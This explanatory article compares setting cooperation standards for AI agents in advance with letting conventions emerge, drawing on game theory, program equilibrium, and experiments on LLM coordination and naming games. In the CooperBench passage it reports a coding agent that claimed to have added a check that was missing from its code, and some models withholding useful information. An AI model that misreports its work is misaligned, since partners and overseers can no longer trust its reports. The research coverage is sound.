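# Setting cooperation standards for AI agents before deployment or letting conventions emerge

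## What is a cooperation standard for AI agents?

A cooperation standard for AI agents is a rule that developers agree on in advance for how their agents will deal with agents from other developers. An AI agent here means a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as by looking things up, running other software, writing messages and placing orders. A company that runs all the agents in a system can decide how they work together, but nobody has that authority once its agents deal directly with those of suppliers, customers and rivals. The agents then need a shared way to make offers, give promises the other side can rely on, divide the gains from a deal and handle disagreements. Developers can write those rules before capable agents are in wide use or let them form through use.

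In *Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols*, Google employees Saboo and Overholt (2026) built a demonstration agent that does the purchasing for a restaurant. It checks the salmon stock, asks remote agents for the day's price and quality grade, orders ten pounds from a wholesaler and pays within limits set by the owner. Suppose this agent meets a hotel group's purchasing agent, built by a different developer. The wholesaler offers a bulk price on any delivery large enough to fill a van, but neither company buys that much alone. Both companies save money if their agents name the same delivery day; otherwise, each pays the ordinary price.

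### Standards and conventions

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. The usual example is which side of the road to drive on, since left and right are equally safe as long as everyone drives on the same side. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this example for AI agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and write that people can design a convention for agents or agents can arrive at one over time by adapting to one another.

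A cooperation standard exists once the people setting it have agreed on it, even if no agent obeys it. A convention exists only while agents follow it, and nobody needs to have written it down or noticed it. If the developers of the restaurant's and hotel's agents sign a document requiring joint orders to go on the earliest day either agent proposes, they have set a cooperation standard. If instead, in March, the two agents happened to settle on Monday and kept choosing it because it had worked before, they have a convention. A standard that most agents obey is also a convention, and people sometimes write a standard by recording an existing habit.

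### What a message protocol leaves open

Most of the rules that developers have so far agreed for AI agents are message protocols, which are standards for the form of exchanges, such as how an agent identifies itself, how other agents find it, and what a valid request looks like. The best known are MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, which connects agents to one another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, A2A has four basic objects, which are a task, a message, an artifact (whatever the task produces), and a card that describes an agent. The restaurant's agent can use these to fetch the hotel agent's card, open a task and propose Monday, and the hotel's agent can reply with Thursday. Both programs can receive and parse every message correctly and the companies still won't have a joint order.

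Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 agent protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that they handle transport and format increasingly well but do little to help two agents confirm that they understand a request in the same way. For example, a human travel agent told to book a flight to Springfield would ask whether the customer meant Illinois or Massachusetts, but the protocols have no built-in step for asking. In a similar example about a booking to New York, *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes A2A and MCP as standards for a message's "envelope".

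Better shared meaning would not get the salmon delivered, though, because both agents already know what Thursday is. They lack compatible bargaining policies, the rules by which each agent decides what to demand, accept, refuse or commit to. Current protocols contain very little on this. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine protocols by what the agent connects to, what kind of data it exchanges, whether the protocol keeps track of a session, how agents discover each other and how far the message format can change. None of these dimensions concerns the terms on which two agents should settle.

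In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) found that one of the five protocols they compared, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, has message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. Agents can use these to bargain, but the protocol gives no guidance on when to accept an offer. Payment rules go a bit further. In Saboo and Overholt's demonstration, the owner lists the approved merchants and sets a spending limit, above which a manager has to sign. But a limit of $300, for example, doesn't settle whether the agent should hold out for $250. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses A2A to carry negotiation and notes that the A2A specification does not define negotiation as such. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known earlier work that checks whether the offers agents exchange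 over these protocols make strategic sense.

A developer may not know its own agent's bargaining policy. Torges points out in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that with current machine learning, the policy may exist only implicitly in the behaviour that training produced. An agent might refuse lopsided offers because refusing was rewarded during training, or because it imitates people who refuse them, without anyone at the company having decided that it should. So two agents from separate training runs can have different ideas of an acceptable deal.

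Outright breakdown seems rare, at least in simple trades. In the experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyer and supplier agents with private information closed 98.4% of deals when the buyer moved first and 99.4% when the supplier did. But they took about three rounds, compared with 1 to 1.5 for the ideal bargainers in the benchmark, and when the experimenters penalized delay, the agents captured only about two thirds of the possible value. Price is also fairly easy to bargain over because the two sides can meet somewhere in the middle, which they can't do when choosing between two delivery days.

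### Two coordination games

Suppose that both companies are indifferent between Monday and Thursday, so long as they choose the same day. Each gains 1 from any match and 0 from a mismatch. Game theorists call this pure coordination. The agents need only a message protocol to solve it, because if one proposes Monday, the other has no reason to refuse. Hammond and colleagues note more generally that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one announce its choice and the rest follow.

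Now suppose that Monday suits the restaurant better and Thursday suits the hotel better, although each still prefers a joint order on the wrong day to no joint order. This is Bach or Stravinsky, named after two people who would rather go to any concert together than go alone, but who like different composers. The restaurant's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Hotel picks Monday | Hotel picks Thursday |
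|---|---|---|
| **Restaurant picks Monday** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Restaurant picks Thursday** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Torges calls this a mixed-motive coordination problem: everyone prefers some agreement to none, but they disagree about which one. If the agents have to choose at the same moment, with no convention to go on, the game has one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone) that treats them alike. In it, each agent picks its own company's favourite day three times in five. The days then match in only 12 cases out of 25, and each company gains 1.2 on average. That is worse than the 2 it would get from a joint order on the day it likes less. Miscoordination is the general name for this kind of waste, a bad outcome that arises because agents follow incompatible conventions though a better one was open to all of them. (Hammond and colleagues keep the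 word for agents with shared goals, and would file the delivery dispute under conflict.)

More talk may not help here, because the agents face the same conflict when they argue about the day as when they choose it. If the companies order together every week, the hotel's agent may even gain by holding out, giving up one discount in the hope of getting Thursday for the rest of the year. A credible commitment, meaning a binding restriction on one's later choices that others can verify, does settle the matter in favour of whoever commits first. If both commit at once to different days, both lose the discount.

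Goodwill isn't enough either, because two agents can have different but reasonable ideas of fair dealing. If we change the payoffs, as Torges does with the concerts, so that Monday produces the larger total saving and Thursday the more equal one, an agent that maximises the total will choose Monday and an agent that shares gains evenly will choose Thursday. Two agents with the same policy would get the discount every week, but a mixed pair would never get it.

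### Agents that can read each other's code

Software might avoid these problems because a program, unlike a human negotiator, can hand over its source code. Program games model this case, with each player submitting a program that can read the other player's program before acting.

The standard test of cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Defecting is therefore better for each player whatever the other does, and when they play only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

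In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. The players write their programs in a language they have both agreed on. A computer runs both programs and lets each read its own text and the other's. Each program then outputs a move, and the players collect the payoffs. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

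If both players submit this program, the texts match and both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, and both cooperate in a single round with no reputation at stake.

Tennenholtz proves that in any game, not just the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs of this type can sustain every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what that player could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. This solves the problem of trust but doesn't help players choose among equilibria. In the delivery game, two copies of a program that names Monday are an equilibrium, and so are two copies of one that names Thursday. The developers would still need a way to arrive at the same text.

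The two programs cooperate only if their source code is identical. Critch observes that adding a comment to one copy makes them defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. They also defect if one is in C++ and the other in Python. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A developer could add a list of approved partners to the program, but Barasz and colleagues dislike this because somebody has to do all the reasoning about whom to trust beforehand.

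Their alternative is a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if and only if it finds one. No opponent can exploit it as long as the proof system is sound. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem that each would wait for the other to move first and both would defect. Critch reports that every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw try to work out this outcome got it wrong at first.

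The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove the statement "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that its opponent cooperates, so its code makes it cooperate, and S is true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both FairBots then find the proof and cooperate. Critch extended the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, as any real program must. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since verified this kind of cooperation by machine.

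FairBots rely on some shared logic instead of shared text. They can differ in wording, programming language and even proof system, but Barasz and colleagues require both proof systems to be able to prove everything in some common core strong enough to support the argument above.

Simulation is another tolerant method, besides proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Without the small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that this program cooperates with FairBot and with two other proof-based designs. Incompatible methods are therefore less of a worry in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since developers could pick quite different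 approaches and their agents could still cooperate.

However, this guarantee can fail with one of the designs, PrudentBot. It also requires proof that its opponent would defect, with at least some set probability, against a program that always defects. If that threshold is 99% and the simulating program cooperates at random 5% of the time, PrudentBot defects, even though both developers wanted cooperation and chose numbers that looked harmless.

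LLM agents are a long way from this setting. It is much harder to prove anything about a language model than about a program of a few lines, and A2A, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, treats other agents as opaque, so a partner sees an agent's card and the progress of the task but not its memory, model or plan. Program games are still useful because they remove the usual explanations for failure. The developers are willing to cooperate and nothing is hidden, yet their programs still need identical text, a common core of logic or compatible settings. In a game with more than one good outcome, such as Bach or Stravinsky, they also need a common way to choose one.

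### Before deployment or through use

Developers could establish that common element before their agents are in wide use by agreeing on message formats, a bargaining policy, or something more limited, such as a safe Pareto improvement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

Labs can also let a cooperation standard emerge after deployment. Torges describes a scenario in which two labs release systems that interact badly, neither lab has a good theory of why, and both tinker until later versions cooperate. He guesses that the chances of this working depend a lot on how fast and how continuously AI develops, since the process needs repeated releases and a clear signal when something has gone wrong.

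The main worry about setting rules before deployment is that developers would lock in an immature design. They have little experience of capable agents from different companies bargaining with each other, and a rule that looks neutral can favor one side. For example, a standard that places joint orders on the earliest day either agent proposes gives the restaurant its preferred Monday every week.

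Waiting also means that some deals fail or go slowly in the meantime. When the deals are over salmon, the losses are small. Torges considers AI systems that bargain over territory and are backed by destructive weapons, where one rejected offer could mean war and there might be no later round to learn from. Waiting doesn't keep the options open for long, either. Kang and Diponegoro, who want protocols to include rules for group decisions among agents, warned in June 2026 that the time to propose a design was running short because ad hoc practice would soon produce de facto standards.

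Either course also risks producing rules that nobody can revise. Once thousands of companies' agents rely on a rule, a company that changes it alone mostly loses partners, so it keeps the old rule even if everyone agrees that a better one exists. A convention that formed through use can trap its followers in this way as easily as a written standard can, and it may be harder to revise, since a written standard has authors who can publish a second version.

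## What happens when agents with no shared convention meet?

Agents that follow incompatible conventions can each seem to work perfectly until they meet. The standard way to train cooperative agents is self-play, in which an agent practises with the same partners it will later be tested with, often copies of itself. Cross-play tests an agent with partners that its developer did not train or design it to work with, which is closer to what happens when the restaurant's agent first contacts the hotel's.

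Suppose that the two agents place joint orders for ten weeks without exchanging messages. Neither company cares which day it is, and the pair scores a point for each week in which both agents name the same day. Agent A always names Monday. Agent B names Monday in the first week and Thursday after that. Agent C names Thursday in the sixth week and Monday in every other week. A cross-play matrix gives the score for each pairing:

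| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| **B** | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| **C** | 9 | 2 | 10 |

The diagonal shows self-play, where every agent scores 10 out of 10. A and B score 1 out of 10 together, and neither developer could have discovered this by testing its own agent.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses scores like these to define a convention. J(x, y) is the average score when agent x plays with agent y. Two agents share a convention if J(x, y) ≥ min(J(x, x), J(y, y)) − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. They follow incompatible conventions if J(x, y) ≤ min(J(x, x), J(y, y)) − δ, where δ is larger than ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 5, A and C share a convention and B follows an incompatible one. Under this definition, incompatible conventions can be equally good.

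### Language models that cannot confer

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested language models in nine small games of this kind. Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner at the first attempt, without prior contact. The two players always receive the same reward, so they have nothing to bargain over. The prompts explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high cross-play score.

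In the game Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from her partner, Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which takes 5 points off the score, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or takes half a point and stops. Two conventions earn the full 10, one in which the light means cat and one in which it means dog. Neither is better, and if Alice uses one and Bob the other, they lose 10. Without a convention, it makes sense for Alice to remove the wall, which leaves them with a certain 5.

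Hayler and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. A text agent plays one role and chooses its move when its turn comes. A code agent reads the rules and writes a program for both roles before the game starts. Five models acted as code agents: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. These are their average scores in six of the games, next to what a pair could get by playing safe:

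| Game | Safe option | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Cat & Dog over ten rounds | 50 | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric version | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Narrow Tunnel | none | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Brittle Bridge | none | −185 | −86 | −147 |

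In the first three games, programs by different models did worse than a pair that played safe. Pairing programs by the same model didn't reliably help. In Cat & Dog, programs that Gemini wrote on separate occasions always agreed with each other, but three pairs of programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5.

Tiny Hanabi is a card game in which the first player's move can signal which card it holds. The symmetric version was easier for the models than the original, even though it has two equally good codes and the original has a single best one. It was easier because the models all chose the same alphabetical code (A for card 1, C for card 2). In the original, they split between that code and the best one.

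In Narrow Tunnel, two agents have to swap ends through a gap that fits only one. Hayler and colleagues modelled it on a real case, shown in a video that co-author Jakob Foerster posted in July 2024. Two Waymo driverless cars met at a narrow passage, and neither could get past because each yielded to the other. Yielding works well with human drivers, who then go through. Both cars belonged to the same company, so a single developer can have this problem too.

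The text agents also did badly. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each paired with a copy of itself, had high failure rates in seven of the nine games, and the Grok pair failed in 53% of its Cat & Dog games. In one game between different models, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted in its reasoning that any code would be arbitrary, then turned the light on for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, reasoned that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean dog.

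Hayler and colleagues nevertheless found the code agents more brittle. They judged this from the agents' reasoning and programs, because the two kinds of agent faced different tests and their scores aren't directly comparable. A code agent writes both halves of the plan, so any private convention works inside its own program. Many programs put cat before dog and on before off, so a lit bulb meant cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so a dark bulb meant cat. In German the order of the animals would flip too, since *Hund* comes before *Katze* alphabetically. The programs also rarely allowed for unexpected moves by a partner. In another game, where a player hints at a card by showing a related one, text agents matched human scores by reasoning about what the hint implied. The code agents fell back on sorting and numbering the cards, and did poorly.

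Hayler and colleagues wrote a few lines of shared text that they call a coordination-friendly definition. It tells an agent to reject any plan that relies on a signal or a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. Four models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2) then played Cat & Dog as text agents in every combination. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the text, and all 16 combinations scored exactly 5 with it.

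The text is in effect a small cooperation standard, and it also shows that a standard can lower scores. Over ten rounds, partners have time to build a convention as they play. Grok 4.1 Fast, paired with a copy of itself, averaged 95.8 out of 100 without the shared text. With it, the pair played safe in every round and got 50. The text also did little for code agents outside two of the games.

### Training an agent to find its partner's convention

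Developers could instead train agents to work out what a stranger is doing. Sriraman and colleagues do this with small game-playing networks in an October 2026 revision of *ConventionPlay*. They drop the strict definition above and let conventions overlap, because some agents can follow several.

Their method first trains a population of agents in separate self-play runs, and each agent settles on one fixed convention. An algorithm then groups the agents by their rows in the cross-play matrix, which would put A and C from the example above in one group and B in another. Next, the method trains a set of adaptable partners, each with only some of the groups, so that each can follow a few conventions but not all of them. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptable partners. It can't tell at the start which kind it has met, so it learns to try a better convention for a few rounds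 and to switch to the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

Sriraman and colleagues compared it with earlier methods in three games: matching actions over twenty trials, meeting at one of six landmarks, and dividing the steps of a manufacturing job. When all conventions were equally good, it did about as well as the others. When some were better, it scored 10 to 50% higher with adaptable partners, but up to 5% lower with fixed ones because probing them brought no benefit. Its advantage was largest in the manufacturing game, where agents trained by earlier methods often waited for each other to commit.

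So training can replace some of what a standard does, at least where there are few possible conventions. Sriraman and colleagues leave open whether this would work with many. It is also less clear how well two such agents do together. In the first version of the paper, copies of the final agent reached only 60% of the best available score in a matching game with unequal payoffs, while the best rival method reached 92%. This may be because both copies were trying to lead. But in the landmark game with unequal payoffs, the copies did slightly better than the rivals.

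### Agents with different ideas of fairness

In all these games the players want the same thing. An earlier paper, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), studied agents that want different things. In one of its games, an asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the players get payoffs of 4 and 1 if they both choose Bach, and 2 each if they both choose Stravinsky. As with the delivery days, the choice is between the larger total and the more equal split.

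Researchers trained agents separately by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then paired them. Some agents had an explicit rule of fairness. Others used a learning method called LOLA, which has no such rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the agents still cooperated. In the bargaining games, scores fell a little when both agents had the same idea of fairness and sharply when they had different ones. The LOLA agents reached different outcomes from one training run to the next, although nobody had given them different aims. In a bargaining game played on a grid, some agents mistook a partner's fair-minded moves for cheating and punished the partner.

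Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable fairness rules. If the partner turned out to be following a different rule, the agent picked again from its list. These agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. But when an agent that accepts either of two rules meets a partner that accepts only one, they always end up with the partner's rule. Each developer therefore has a reason to shorten its agent's list, and if both do so, the agents may again make incompatible demands.

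These were small networks in toy games, and their designers assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs. Language models have since shown similar differences. Akata and colleagues (2025), cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found that GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round of a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, where people usually end up taking turns. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several providers and found that they behaved similarly in competitive games, but their cooperation rates differed by a factor of up to 48. Some model families became more cooperative from one generation to the next and others less, so an upgrade may change how a partner behaves.

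### Could the agents just talk it through?

Most deployed agents can send messages, and Cat & Dog would be trivial if Alice could write "cat". Davidson, Fourney and colleagues argue in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) that agents will have to rely on flexible conversation, because nobody can write a protocol for every situation or make other companies use it.

Their own experiment gives this view mixed support. They paired 32 models to solve mazes on a 6 × 6 grid. Each agent saw a map with about half the squares hidden, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns. Nearly all models did worse paired with a copy of themselves than alone, even when the lone model had to combine the same two partial maps.

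In one failed run, an agent gave positions as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same either way, so neither agent noticed at first. The agents could have caught this by talking, and pairs with a good opening message often did. When OpenAI's o3 spoke first to the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair averaged 0.77, on a scale where 1 is a solved maze. When the weaker model spoke first, they averaged 0.62, partly because o3 copied its partner's looser style. The useful openings set out a coordinate system and defined each symbol, so the agent that spoke first was proposing a small standard during the task.

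In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent added a different feature to its own copy of the same software, and the experimenters merged the results. The agents could message each other at any time, but pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

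Messages reduced merge conflicts, where both agents edit the same lines. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5% otherwise. But messages did not improve the overall success rate. In one case the agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and attributed only 26% to poor communication. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In the remaining 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner worked in a separate copy and could not verify the report.

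A rule requiring agents to attach the changed lines to such claims might have exposed that promise, but more talk would not have. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), an explicit protocol similarly helped models that had trouble carrying out a joint task. Other models understood the task but withheld information, even though sharing it had no downside for them. Those models improved when given a small bonus for sharing.

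These models will improve, and some evidence suggests that their teamwork will too. In Davidson and colleagues' mazes, larger models and those that reason at length tended to collaborate better. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams on simulated physical tasks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 performed fairly steadily as teams grew from two to four agents, while weaker models declined more sharply. But more capable models don't always coordinate better. In Cat & Dog, Hayler and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall with less reasoning but did so 74% of the time when it reasoned for longer. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in at most 11% of cases, compared with about 75% for the older GPT-5.2. In *AgentWorld* (2026), which gives longer jobs to teams of 3 to 20 agents, the best of four frontier models succeeded 52% of the time. Teams failed partly because agents didn't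 pass on important information.

A more capable agent is also no more likely to give way when the two sides want different things. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), driving agents bargained in words, and 330 of 1,080 trials ended without agreement. The exchange escalated in all 330, but in only 2.7% of the trials that ended in agreement. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick's coordination in repeated games of Bach or Stravinsky improved modestly without messages and declined slightly with them.

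Buying and selling goes more smoothly, as the near-universal agreement between buyer and supplier agents in the previous section suggests. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) also found that agents reach deals easily, but the deals are often poor. Claude did best at finding efficient deals, meaning ones that left no value unclaimed, and found them 21.2% of the time. Only 8.5% of its deals were both efficient and evenly split.

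## Can AI agents develop good conventions by themselves?

Agents that meet only once have to guess what the other will do, but agents that deal with one another every week can base their predictions on past dealings, and this may be enough to produce a convention that nobody designed.

The philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* describes how conventions can emerge by themselves. When people gain from matching each other's behaviour, a precedent gives each of them a reason to expect the others to repeat it, and each repetition strengthens that precedent. Lewis also required that some other pattern would have worked if everyone had followed it, as when a group that orders on Mondays could have ordered on Thursdays instead.

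*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) presents a mathematical model of how conventions emerge. In each period, players are drawn at random from a large population. Each player looks at an incomplete sample of past games and chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. The players need only a little rationality and no common knowledge of one another's reasoning.

Suppose a city has many restaurants and hotels, and their agents pair up at random to place joint orders. As before, a restaurant gets 3 from a match on Monday and 2 from a match on Thursday, and a hotel gets the reverse. Each agent looks at ten past orders. A restaurant's agent should pick Monday if more than four of the ten hotels in its sample did, and a hotel's agent should pick Monday only if more than six of ten restaurants did. If the early orders happen to lean strongly towards Monday, both kinds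 of agent pick Monday, the samples fill up with Mondays, and no agent has a reason to change. A run of early Thursdays would have led the same agents to settle on Thursday, so in this game the early orders determine both the convention and which side gets the better deal.

Mistakes can undo a convention if enough of them happen close together. Young proved that when mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of the long run on one convention. In simple games with two options, this is the convention that takes more mistakes to dislodge, which isn't always the better one. Suppose an agent saves 3 by ordering alone, whatever its partner does, while pooling saves 4 if both agents pool and nothing otherwise. Pooling is then worthwhile only if the partner pools more than three times in four. If everyone pools, an agent stops pooling once mistakes make up just over a quarter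 of its sample, but if everyone orders alone, mistakes have to make up more than three quarters before anyone starts pooling. The population will therefore mostly order alone, although everyone would save more by pooling.

The fact that a convention forms is therefore no evidence that it is good. How well it resists people who want to change it is a separate question.

### The naming game

Most experiments on whether AI agents form conventions use the naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, a program picks two agents at random. Each gets a list of ten letters in a fresh random order and chooses one without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns its partner's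 choice and adds the result to its memory of the last five games. The instructions tell the agent to maximise its own points and don't mention a group, so it has no reason to look for a letter that everyone could use.

Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. With all four models, several letters were about equally popular at first, and then the whole group settled on one of them. All but the Llama 2 groups did so by round 15. That is about thirty games per agent if a round has as many pairings as there are agents, which is how the same researchers count in later papers. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

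Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents might be repeating material from their training data. When they showed 14 models the instructions and asked what the set-up resembled, most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked interpreted the game as one against a single partner. An agent that followed the textbook advice for two players and stuck to the first letter that worked would prevent a group-wide convention, because different pairs start with different letters.

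This dispute matters less to developers than to social scientists, because agents that converge only because they have read about convergence still converge. It matters more to developers whether the result survives small changes in the set-up. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with twelve open-weight models. Ten of them usually formed a convention when every agent saw the ten names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, seven of the eight models retested still converged every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Other changes did more damage. Phi-3 mini formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same description.

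Bin Tareaf attributes the quick agreement to copies of one model leaning towards the same names before they have played. This limits what we can learn from the experiments about agents from different developers, because every group consisted of copies of a single model. In Cat & Dog, for example, programs by different models picked clashing codes. Repeated play would probably fix many such clashes, since an agent that fails to match usually switches, but these experiments don't test that. They also used models from 2025 or earlier.

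### Which convention wins

Ashery and colleagues found that groups of agents in the naming game can settle on one letter more often than another, even though the letters are equally good. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, they first asked single agents with no memory to choose, 10,000 times for most models. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. Llama 2 groups settled on M in 36 of 40 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups did so in 26 of 40, a split that chance alone could have produced.

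The bias comes from how agents react to their memories, so testing only their first move could not have revealed it. After failing twice, first by playing M against Q and then Q against M, Llama 3.1 chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, an unbiased agent would choose Q 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 chose it only 45% of the time.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied what happens as groups of LLM agents grow. Running thousands of copies of a model is expensive, so they replaced each copy with a lookup table. An agent that remembers up to five games with two words can have 1,365 different memories, and the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory. They could then simulate very large groups without calling the model again, and the results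 closely matched those from groups of real LLM agents.

Flint and colleagues used eleven pairs of words from a benchmark on stereotypes. Groups sometimes exaggerated a preference that single agents already had, sometimes developed one that single agents lacked, and sometimes reversed one. A single Llama 3.1 agent given "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings, but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups settled on "his". Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean this gap between what agents prefer alone and what they settle on together, not a conflict with human values.

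Group size strongly affected which convention the agents adopted. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 almost always. For some pairs of words, the outcome became certain with only two agents, while for others it took about 10,000. A few large Llama groups never settled on a word.

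In small groups, the convention depends on the group's history, as in the delivery example, but in large groups it depends on the model's leanings. This weakens one argument for emergence, that separate groups will try different conventions and the better ones will spread. If every large group running on the same model adopts the same convention, there are no alternatives to compare. A developer who tests 24 agents also can't be sure which convention 10,000 of them would adopt.

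In these simulations any agent could meet any other, unlike in most markets. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed up to 100,000 simulated agents on networks where each dealt only with its neighbours. Agreement took up to twelve times as long when each agent had only four neighbours. The winning word changed in only 2 of 42 combinations of model and word pair. But fixed partners sometimes helped agents agree. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when they mixed freely, but always did when each kept the same four partners.

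### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied this with people in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. They recruited 194 participants for ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had a convention, the researchers added a committed minority who always used a different name.

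In the five groups where this minority was smaller than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold isn't universal, and in their model the threshold is lower when people remember fewer past rounds.

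Ashery and colleagues repeated the test with AI agents, starting each group with everyone agreed on one letter. The table gives the smallest committed minority that overturned it:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

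Claude came close to the human figure. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without outside pressure. Of the nine models Bin Tareaf tested this way, two gave up their convention when 20% of the group opposed it, five needed 30% or 40%, and two kept it even at 40%. So there is no single tipping point for AI agents, and a developer can't infer one from the human experiments.

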